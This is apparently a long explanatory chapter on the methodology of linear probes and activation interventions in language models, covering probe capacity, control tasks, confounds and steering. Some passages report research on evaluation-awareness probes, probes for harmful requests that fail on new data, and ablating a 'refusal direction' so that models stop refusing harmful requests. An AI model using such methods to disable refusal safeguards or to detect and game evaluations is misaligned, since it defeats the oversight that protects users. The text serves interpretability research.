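If we replaced the labels on the 2,000 emails with coin flips, a hyperplane could still separate heads from tails perfectly. Requiring the score w·a to be 1 for every heads email and −1 for every tails email gives 2,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, the entries of w. These equations have a solution as long as no activation is a weighted sum of the others.

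The same holds for all 2^4000 ways of labelling any 4,000 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions. Points are in general position when every subset no larger than the number of dimensions is linearly independent. This rules out coincidences such as three points in three-dimensional space lying on one plane through the origin.

Cover (1965) is the usual reference for what happens with more points, although Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometry to Steiner, who proved it for two and three dimensions in 1826. Let C(p, N) be the number of labellings of p points in N dimensions that a hyperplane through the origin can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. Every labelling that was separable before stays separable with at least one label for the new point. If a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through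 the new point, a tiny nudge puts the point on either side, so both labels work. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(p, N − 1) labellings. Therefore

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1),

and repeating the step gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

When p is no larger than N, the bracket adds up to 2^(p−1), so all 2^p labellings are separable. When p is 2N, exactly half are separable, so in 4,096 dimensions a hyperplane can separate half of all possible labellings of 8,192 points. The fraction then falls quickly and is practically zero by 10,000 points. A probe's constant c lets the hyperplane move off the origin, which makes fitting slightly easier.

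So 100% training accuracy on 2,000 or 4,000 emails is no evidence that the model represents formality. Cover also showed that a new point is likely to be ambiguous until the number of training points exceeds the capacity of the separating surfaces, which is 2N for these hyperplanes. A point is ambiguous if some hyperplanes that fit the training data put it in one class and some put it in the other. Alain and Bengio had a severe version of this problem because early layers of one of their networks produced a few million numbers per image. They suggested fitting probes to a random subset of the numbers or averaging over regions of the image.

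### What a held-out score establishes

If a probe has only memorised coin flips, testing it on new emails will show this, because it will label only about half of them correctly. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a similar check on probes that predict whether medical answers are correct. With the real labels, AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77. After the researchers shuffled the training labels and refitted the probes, AUROC averaged 0.49 over all layers.

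Their shuffled probes also show that choosing the best layer can inflate the score. If you keep only the best layer for each of the 16 combinations of model and writing style, the average score rises to about 0.56, and one combination reaches 0.62. Shuffling left no real signal to find, so the increase comes from selecting layers that scored high by chance. The data for choosing a layer should therefore be separate from the data for the final score.

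Suppose the formality probe avoids these problems and gets 94% of 400 held-out emails right. The researchers can conclude that, in this model, at this layer and token position, a linear map fitted to 1,600 examples recovers the label for about 94% of emails like the ones they sampled. The margin of error is a little over two percentage points. The score is also a lower bound on how accurate a linear map can be, since more data or a better fitting method might find a better one.

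How impressive 94% is depends on the baseline. If 90% of the emails were informal, always answering "informal" would score 90%. Even with balanced classes, a simple classifier that sees only the text might do well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, argues that such a classifier is the right baseline. Its best probe scored 0.97, 17 points above what surface features of the prompts could explain, and only that difference requires the activations.

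A high score doesn't show that training created the representation. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. Its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%, because even a random transformation can make an image easier to classify. Researchers train probes on control tasks with arbitrary labels to judge how much of a score reflects the probe's own ability to learn. They need an intervention to find out whether the model uses the information.

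### Labels that track something else

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists two related weaknesses of probes: they need carefully chosen data, and they detect correlations rather than causal variables. For example, if most of the formal emails in a sample are also long, a probe trained to detect formality could detect length instead and still score well on held-out emails from the same sample. Collecting more emails in the same way won't remove this confound.

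Devbunova measured a confound of this kind in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers typically look for it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from real users' requests. But benchmark questions also have a recognisable layout, such as four options marked A to D. Devbunova trained such probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,076 prompts of each kind with similar length distributions. She then had another model rewrite the users' requests as benchmark questions.

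The table shows how often the probes classified prompts as tests. The second probe's training data also included conversational test prompts and rewritten user requests, so layout no longer predicted the label.

| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained with layout varied |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
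| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to detect layout rather than formal language, since rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. Nguyen and colleagues had compared their earlier probes with simple rules about prompt length and special tokens, but a benchmark's layout includes more than those two features.

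The second probe's 100% accuracy is harder to interpret. All the conversational test prompts were opening lines from one collection of dialogues, which Devbunova treats only as an approximation of a conversational test. The probe may have learned to recognise that collection, so its accuracy doesn't establish that the model represents being tested.

### A change of dataset

A probe that relies on a confound in one dataset will fail on another where the confound doesn't hold. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in seven models, mainly using a support vector machine, a standard method that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Accuracy was between 98.8% and 100% on held-out requests from the training datasets, but between 0% and 30.5% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests not used in training.

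Every HarmBench request in this test was harmful, so a probe that always answered "harmless" would score 0%, not 50%. The low scores therefore mean that the probes missed most of the harmful requests. We can't tell from the scores whether the probes' direction was wrong or only their threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't carry over to another. Its probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

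Wang and colleagues have other evidence that the direction was wrong. They replaced the dangerous content in harmful requests with something innocent, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these as harmful. When the researchers rephrased the same innocent requests, accuracy on two of the datasets rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. A badly placed threshold wouldn't explain why the wording mattered so much. On the original datasets, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes, which suggests that high accuracy there required little understanding of harm.

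Some choices make probes more robust, but an ordinary held-out test may not show which. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct, and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. For short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one type of probe scored 0.63 on a middle layer and 0.54 on the final layer when the training and test data matched. When the probes were trained on a varied mix of data that excluded the test dataset, the scores fell to 0.46 and 0.26. Even the middle-layer score of 0.46 was lower than the 0.57 the researchers got, without any training, from the probability the model gave its own answer. Probes that averaged over the answer's tokens were also more robust than those that read a single token. This type of probe is a small neural network,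 so the exact figures may not apply to linear probes.

Text that differs in length or structure can cause the same trouble. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with shifts to very long inputs and to conversations with several turns.

A probe can fail on new data even when the activations encode the property. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could still do well on each dataset when trained and tested on that dataset alone. The information was there, but its relationship to the activations had changed. The researchers in the formality study could run the same check by fitting a new probe to poems. If it did well on other poems, formality would be linearly decodable in both kinds of text, though not with the same probe. If it did badly, the model might not represent formality in poems, or might represent it in a form that no linear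 probe can decode.

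## Why probes are restricted to linear maps

If a linear probe for formality fails on poems, a more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, might succeed. Many researchers would give that success little weight. They argue that a model's activations contain nearly all the information in the text, and that a flexible enough probe can use this information to compute a property itself. The probe can therefore succeed whether or not the model has worked out the property, so its success is weak evidence about the model unless researchers restrict what the probe can do. Most of them restrict it to linear maps, but that choice needs a separate argument.

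### What the activations keep

If a probe were powerful enough to reconstruct a poem from a model's activation, it could then classify the poem's formality from the reconstructed text. It would score well even if the model had no representation of formality. The same is true of any other property that can be worked out from the text, such as whether the number of letters is prime.

Activations seem to contain enough information to recover the input text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models give different activations for different texts. They also ran billions of tests on six models without finding two texts that shared an activation, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises the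 proof and its caveats. The result holds "almost surely", meaning that exceptions have probability zero when the initial weights are random, and the proof treats activations as real numbers, although computers store them with limited precision.

Information can be present but hard to extract, as in an encrypted letter. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the activations uniquely determine the input text, and the difficulty is computing that text efficiently.

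### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that predates the large transformers, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories. For comparison, they created a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets one random category and keeps it wherever it appears, so "pizza" might always be labelled a preposition. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

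A second set of probes had to find each word's grammatical parent, the word it depends on in the sentence. In the control task, each word's parent was again chosen at random to be itself, the first word or the last word, and the choice stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The simplest of these probes was bilinear, meaning it scored a pair of words by multiplying entries of their two activations.

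| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Grammatical parent | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent | Neural network, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The neural network probe beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points at predicting parts of speech and was far better at memorising, so the probe itself may account for the gain. Its lead was 3.3 points at predicting each word's grammatical parent. Hewitt and Liang found that neural networks stayed ahead on this second task even after being tuned for selectivity, and concluded that some of ELMo's information about sentence structure isn't available to a bilinear probe.

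Cutting the networks' hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 also raised their selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, didn't reliably increase selectivity. Linear probes were selective without this tuning, but they still got 71% of the random labels right. That is less surprising given Cover's result on how many labellings a hyperplane can separate.

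Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes there rely on its identity. They reject Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes to thermometers and instead compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

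Researchers still use such controls, adapted to whatever shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched back into the model. Activations from early steps worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To account for this, the paper trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

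Random labels may not isolate the probe's contribution, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that got 74% of random part-of-speech labels right, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't encode a random task. Each random label depends only on the word, so activations that make words easy to recognise also make the control task easy.

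### The case for the biggest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and an activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the property, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. No probe can achieve an average log loss below H(T | R), so H(T) minus the probe's loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this definition, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds the property in the activations.

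Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. The real task depends on context because many words are ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but the control task gives each word one fixed label. The best possible solution is then a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people need it to learn words.

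Their definition creates a problem for probing in general, because it implies that a perfect probe would teach us about the language and nothing about the model. Processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar, and it doesn't remove any if every sentence has its own activations. The activations of BERT, the transformer they studied, therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

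This definition ignores whether a probe can learn to extract the information from the available data. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, on parts of speech in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information as the fastText vectors, because one can recover the word from the activation and then look up its vector. But in six languages the estimate for BERT was lower. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, even though the researchers had trained 50 deep probes for each estimate and kept the best. The BERT probes had failed to extract information that was there in principle.

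They concluded that the field should define ease of extraction rigorously, and they accepted that simple probes may reveal whether information is in a form that later parts of a model can use. Their objection therefore shows that a simple probe does not measure how much information activations contain, but it may still measure how accessible that information is. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring accessibility by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises a probe for being complicated or slow to learn, but does not require it to be linear.

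### Any network, any algorithm

The problem can also arise with interventions, even though they test what a model does with an activation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed this for causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm.

In one of their tasks, the model completes a text in which two people, say Juana and Kristi, find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a model works this way, researchers pass its activation through an invertible function, the alignment map, which is supposed to gather the recorded value into a few known positions. They replace the numbers in those positions with the ones the model produces for a different text, undo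 the map and run the rest of the model. If the output changes as it would under the algorithm, the intervention succeeds.

Researchers usually require the alignment map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that without any restriction, a map with perfect success exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- No layer gives two inputs the same activations.
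- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues' proof supports the second assumption for transformers. The third can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, although language models seem able to produce every token in practice.

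The theorem guarantees only that a map exists. Constructing it requires perfect knowledge of the network and its activations, which Sutter and colleagues call a form of extreme overfitting, so they also tested whether ordinary training could find such maps. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the larger of which had learned the mango task. Nonlinear maps succeeded perfectly even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. These maps worked on held-out texts but failed when the texts used names absent from training. That failure suggests another way to restrict maps, which is to require that they generalise.

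Linear maps came close to perfect success only on the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, using linear maps if there is reason to think the features are linear and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

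### From some restriction to a linear one

These results make a strong case for restricting probes, but researchers could also do that by capping hidden units, training examples or description length. A linear map is practical because it is easy to fit and selective without tuning. A more principled argument for it is that the matrix at the start of each transformer layer can compute a linear readout in one step.

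However, the layer doesn't stop after that step. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to the results and adds them up with new weights, which makes it a neural network with one hidden layer, like the probes that Hewitt and Liang found so unselective. An attention head decides how much one position should draw on another by computing

score = (W_Q·a)·(W_K·b),

where a and b are the activations at the two positions and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. This is a weighted sum of products of entries in a and b. If "accessible" means accessible to the next layer, linear probes will miss some of what is accessible.

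Matching the probe to the layer would bring back the original problem, because a probe that large can memorise a great deal. Even adding just the squares and pairwise products of 4,096 inputs to a linear probe takes about 8.4 million extra weights. Linearity is a reasonable compromise between these risks, but still a choice about method. Lee and colleagues give the example of Hewitt and Manning, who in 2019 used a linear probe to recover distances in syntax trees. They made it linear to stop it from learning to parse, not to test a hypothesis about linear representations.

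A result found with a linear map can still be spurious. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a linear map can connect two unrelated directions. Suppose the first number in an activation is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and no later layer uses it. The second number determines the verb, "is" below zero and "are" above. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5), so both continue with "is". Suppose an alignment map then picks out the diagonal direction (1, 1). Replacing the man's component along it with the woman's adds (1, 1) to his activation, which gives (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although the model doesn't use it. The researchers found such features with linear maps in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

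How much a linear restriction misses depends on how often models use nonlinear representations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causally used variable nonlinearly. *Parasite Features*, however, cites growing evidence of nonlinear encoding. A shortage of examples is weak evidence that nonlinear representations are rare if few people look for them, and Lee and colleagues point out that a study can't rule out better nonlinear alternatives without trying them.

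### A mismatch between two features

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Suppose a model that drafts email replies has an activation (x, y), where x is 1 if the incoming email is formal and −1 if it is casual, and y is defined the same way for the reply. The tones differ at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and match at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

No linear threshold can separate the clashes from the matches. Its score would be w₁x + w₂y + c, and adding the scores of the two clashes gives 2c because the other terms cancel. Adding the scores of the two matches also gives 2c. But if the threshold worked, the first sum would be positive and the second negative. A threshold can get at most three of the four cases right, for instance by predicting a clash whenever x + y is less than 1. If the four cases are equally common, logistic regression does not produce such a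 threshold, because its best fit gives every case a probability of one half. The product xy classifies all four correctly, since it is −1 for a clash and 1 for a match.

Defenders of linear probes accept this failure. They would say that the model represents the two tones but hasn't yet compared them, so a nonlinear probe that detects clashes is doing the comparison itself. The Othello model fits this account. A piece is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, which has the same structure as the clash. That would explain why linear probes did much worse on colour (62–75%) than on "mine" against "yours" (99%), and why an earlier study concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

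Critics can reply that the model's next layer can detect the clash with just two neurons that set negative numbers to zero, because max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x) is 2 for a clash and 0 for a match. But an MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream along some direction, so if the model does make this comparison, a linear probe one layer later should find it. A linear probe's failure on XOR is therefore informative, provided that researchers read it as "not yet computed here" and check later layers.

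### Two features on one line

Now suppose a model places texts along a single direction, and let p be the reading.

| Text | p | p² |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, French | 3 | 9 |
| Formal, English | 1 | 1 |
| Casual, English | −1 | 1 |
| Casual, French | −3 | 9 |

The sign of p gives the register and its absolute value gives the language, so a linear probe can classify register perfectly. For language, a threshold on p classifies at most three of the four texts correctly, and the difference of means is zero because the French and English texts both average zero. A threshold on p² classifies all four texts correctly by language.

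This case is harder for defenders of linear probes. In the email example, a nonlinear probe combined two features that the model already represented separately. Here no other reading contains the language, and something earlier in the model has put French texts further from zero, so it would be odd to say that the model hasn't computed the language yet. The arrangement also violates Olah's version of the hypothesis, in which a longer vector means more of the same feature. A researcher who used only linear probes would report that this layer doesn't represent French, even though the next layer could recover it with two neurons, since max(0, p) + max(0, −p) is the absolute value of p.

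The defenders can answer that French texts might produce larger readings as a side effect of something else, such as rarer words, and that no later layer might use the difference. A probe on p² would score perfectly whether or not later layers use it. Testing this requires changing the size of p while keeping its sign, and checking whether the model switches language. Ordinary steering can't do this for every text because it adds the same vector each time. Adding 2 to p turns formal English into formal French, but it turns casual English into formal English.

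## Testing whether a model uses a direction

A linear probe, like the probe on p², can score perfectly even if no later layer uses the information it decodes. Suppose formality is linearly decodable after block 20. An earlier block may have already computed and used it. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the information remains unless a later layer cancels it. Formality may also lie along a direction that every later weight matrix maps to zero.

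Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activation along it and measuring how the output changes. They can add a vector, project the direction out, swap the component between two inputs, or erase all linear information about the concept. Each test can succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with how the model normally works.

### Four ways to change an activation

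Steering adds a vector v to the activation a at some strength α:

a′ = a + αv.

Directional ablation removes the component along a direction r. If r̂ is r rescaled to length 1, then

a′ = a − (r̂·a) r̂.

Steering shifts every activation by the same amount along a direction, while ablation removes whatever component each activation has along it. If the activations for two texts have values of 3 and −1 along the direction, adding 2 changes them to 5 and 1, while ablation sets both to 0. Zero isn't always neutral. If formal texts have a value of 5 and informal ones 3, zero is lower than both, and the model may write more casually after ablation than it ever did before. Later layers can also add the component back, so researchers often repeat the ablation after each layer.

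Swapping takes the component from another input. To give a the formality of a second text, whose activation is s, a researcher computes

a′ = a + (r̂·(s − a)) r̂.

The rest of the activation a stays the same, and the new component comes from what the model produced for a real text. Lee and colleagues give the general form, which rotates the activation with a learned matrix and then swaps several dimensions at once.

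Erasure has a stricter goal, which is to leave nothing that any linear probe can find. Ablating a probe's direction usually doesn't achieve this. In the earlier two-number example, the average activation was (2, 1) for formal emails and (0, 0) for informal ones, and the best probe direction was (0.5, 1). Projecting out that direction moves the formal average to (1.2, −0.6) and leaves the informal one at (0, 0). The averages still differ, so a new probe can classify about 64% of emails correctly. Projecting out the difference of means, (2, 1), moves the formal average to (0, 0) as well, and no linear probe can then beat chance.

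Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved the general result. If the classes have the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activation, for the loss that logistic regression minimises and others like it. Their method equalises the averages while changing the activations as little as possible. With two classes, it becomes

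a′ = a − [w·(a − m) / (w·δ)] δ,

where m is the overall average, δ the difference of means and w the discriminant. It measures the concept with the best readout and removes it along the displacement. But it can't remove nonlinear information. In the earlier example of two features on one line, French and English texts both average zero, so the method changes nothing and the next layer can still tell them apart.

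An intervention can also change properties other than its target. If formal emails are longer, erasing formality may erase some information about length, and that loss could cause the change in the output. In *How Reliable Are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) compared methods on completeness, which is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. All the methods showed a tradeoff between the two. Nonlinear interventions almost always had a better combined score than linear ones, which suggests that linear methods often miss part of a concept or alter related ones.

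### The refusal direction

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether one direction controls this behavior in each of 13 open-weight models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference between the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at many places in each model. They then used separate instructions to choose the difference vector with the most effect on refusal and the least on anything else.

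The models refused far fewer of the harmful requests in a new test set when that direction was projected out, and they refused harmless requests when the vector was added. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga and called yoga potentially harmful. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal. This is much better evidence than a probe could give, because opposite interventions had opposite effects on new prompts and in several families of models.

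They were more cautious about what the direction represents. They called their result an existence proof and said the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Later work suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who found a direction for harmfulness in the activations at the instruction and another for refusal in the activations just after it. A model could still represent a request as harmful even when its refusal was suppressed.

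The ablation shows that one direction is necessary for refusal, in the sense that refusal depends on the component along it, but not that it is the only such direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others using gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that projecting it out stop refusals without changing the model's answers to harmless requests.

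They then looked for whole cones of such directions. A cone is the set of all sums

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The effect weakened as they added dimensions, but more slowly in larger models.

A cone doesn't by itself show that a model has several mechanisms. Suppose a later layer reads formality with w = (0.5, 1), so the average formal email, (2, 1), gives 2. Projecting out either (2, 1) or w brings this reading to 0. Projecting out (1, 1), which lies between them, leaves (0.5, −0.5) and a reading of −0.25. Every direction in the wedge between w and (2, 1) removes the signal, even though the model has only one readout. But the wedge is always narrower than 90 degrees, so it can't account for several perpendicular directions that each remove the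 signal well.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions weren't independent. Ablating one reduced the other's presence in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. So they set a stricter test, in which removing one direction must leave the cosine between the activation and the other direction unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed. In one small model, Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a larger effect on refusal, as you would expect if they belonged to different mechanisms. The search used the same target responses for every direction, all generated with the original difference-of-means vector. The researchers acknowledge that shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

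*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, some based on safety and others on the model's limited abilities or an unclear request. Each category had its own direction, and similar categories had similar directions. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. Several components remained after ablation. A possible explanation, based on sparse autoencoders, is that the categories share a core of features and differ in others that affect the style of the refusal. So one direction may be enough to control whether a model refuses and still be a poor description of how it represents refusal.

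Yao and colleagues object to using one vector in two mathematical roles. Wollschläger and colleagues also addressed part of this objection by scaling their new directions to the length of the original vector before adding them.

### Steering that works on average

Refusal is an unusually easy behavior to steer. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested steering on many other behaviors in two chat models. The effects varied greatly across behaviors and inputs, and on many inputs the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. Some of the variation came from the models' bias toward particular answers, such as "A" over "B". Behaviors that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other, and the vectors worked less well when the prompts changed.

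*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigates why steering vectors are unreliable in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions. One set tests for a preference for immediate rewards, with questions such as whether the model would take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Braun appended each answer to the question, recorded the two activations, and averaged the difference between them over 250 questions to get a steering vector. He then measured how the vector changed the model's relative preference for the two answers on 500 new questions.

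On average across the datasets, the vectors shifted answers towards the intended behavior, but about a third of the individual answers shifted away from it. That share ranged from 3% in some datasets to 50% in others.

Two geometric measurements predicted which behaviors would be steerable. One was how closely the differences for individual questions aligned with their average, the steering vector. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes the average shorter. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines with the steering vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

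The other measurement was how well the two kinds of answer separated along the steering direction:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2),

where m₊ and m₋ are the average readings for the two kinds of answer and s₊ and s₋ their standard deviations. A higher d′ went with larger effects and fewer answers that shifted the wrong way. Braun also fitted a discriminant, which separated the answers completely even in a dataset that was hard to steer. That would be a striking case of a readable but unsteerable behavior, except that he measured it on the same 1,000 activations he had used to fit the discriminant. In 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane could have separated almost any labelling of them.

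Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. The correlations fit this explanation, but another result complicates it. He built vectors from seven types of training prompt. Some types, such as those that explicitly told the model how to behave, gave much more consistent differences, but no type clearly steered better than the rest. So directional agreement helps predict which behaviors are steerable, but increasing it with better prompts doesn't seem to make a behavior easier to steer. Vectors built from different prompts for the same behavior could also have similar average effects while being almost perpendicular, with cosines as low as 0.07.

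An earlier paper, *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), reports the same experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have a consistent direction that the training data failed to bring out. They also warn that the results come from one model, one steering method and multiple-choice questions.

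### Success by the wrong route

Swapping avoids some of these problems because it uses values from real inputs. But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap can succeed completely along a direction the model doesn't use.

Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is 1 for formal texts and −1 for informal ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, although changing it would affect later layers. The third is also 1 for formal texts and −1 for informal ones, and the model uses it. The output score for formal wording is twice the second number plus the third, so it is 1 for a formal text, with activation (1, 0, 1), and −1 for an informal one, with activation (−1, 0, −1).

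We can now swap the component along (1, 1, 0) from the formal text into the informal one. The difference between the two activations is (2, 0, 2), and its component along that direction is (1, 1, 0). Adding this to the informal activation gives (0, 1, −1), with a score of 2 − 1 = 1. This matches the formal text's score, even though the third number, which normally carries formality, hasn't changed. The swap measured formality using the first number, which doesn't affect the output, and changed the output through the second, which is normally dormant.

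The parasite features in the last section arise in a similar way, but there the model didn't use the swapped concept for the task at all. Here the model does use formality, and the mistake is about where it does so. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in two language tasks, including factual recall, and recommend gathering more evidence before concluding that a subspace is the right one. In the formality example, splitting the direction is enough to reveal the mistake, since swapping the first or second number alone has no effect. Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the diagnosis in a 2024 reply, arguing that the definition of an illusion would also exclude explanations most people would accept, and that the practical examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their swaps. The arithmetic isn't in dispute, so a successful swap still needs a check such as splitting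 the direction.

Strong steering can also mislead through what philosophers call causal preemption, in which one cause produces an effect before another sufficient cause can. An intervention can be so strong that it overrides the mechanisms that normally determine the network's output.

Suppose two mechanisms affect whether a model writes "children" or "kids". The formality direction adds 1 to the log odds of "children", and a mechanism that copies the vocabulary of the preceding text adds or subtracts 3. The total is 4 or −2, which gives "children" a probability of 98% or 12%, so copying largely determines the word. If a researcher increases the formality direction's contribution by 10, the total becomes 14 or 8, and the probability is above 99.9% either way. Formality now seems to control the choice and copying seems irrelevant.

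The experiment shows that the model responds to the formality direction, but not how much that direction contributes to ordinary text. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration has the same limitation. Researchers can check for preemption by using weaker interventions and seeing whether other changes to the input still affect the output. They can also ablate the direction at its normal strength, although a second mechanism may then compensate and hide the direction's usual contribution.

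### What an intervention shows about linearity

A single successful steering example is almost no evidence that a model represents a concept linearly. Adding a small vector v to an activation changes any smooth output by roughly g·v, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Any small v with a positive g·v will therefore increase the output a little, whether the model represents the concept as a line, a circle or something more complicated. In a nonlinear network, g changes from one activation to the next, so the same v may not increase the output at other activations.

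A vector that works on many different inputs is evidence for linearity. The evidence is stronger if the vector's effect grows steadily with its length, stays specific to the concept, and combines with the effects of other vectors. The refusal direction works well across prompts and models, but many of Braun's vectors fail on a third or more of their inputs. Even a vector that meets all these conditions supports only the claim that the concept has a usable direction. The concept could still have other directions, or nonlinear structure that the vector doesn't affect.

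A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength, or added a probe's weights to the activations when a difference of means would have worked. Sadeghi and Becker's results on truthfulness suggest that this last mistake can happen. The model also may not use the concept, or may have another mechanism that compensates for the intervention. None of these explanations would be evidence against a linear representation.

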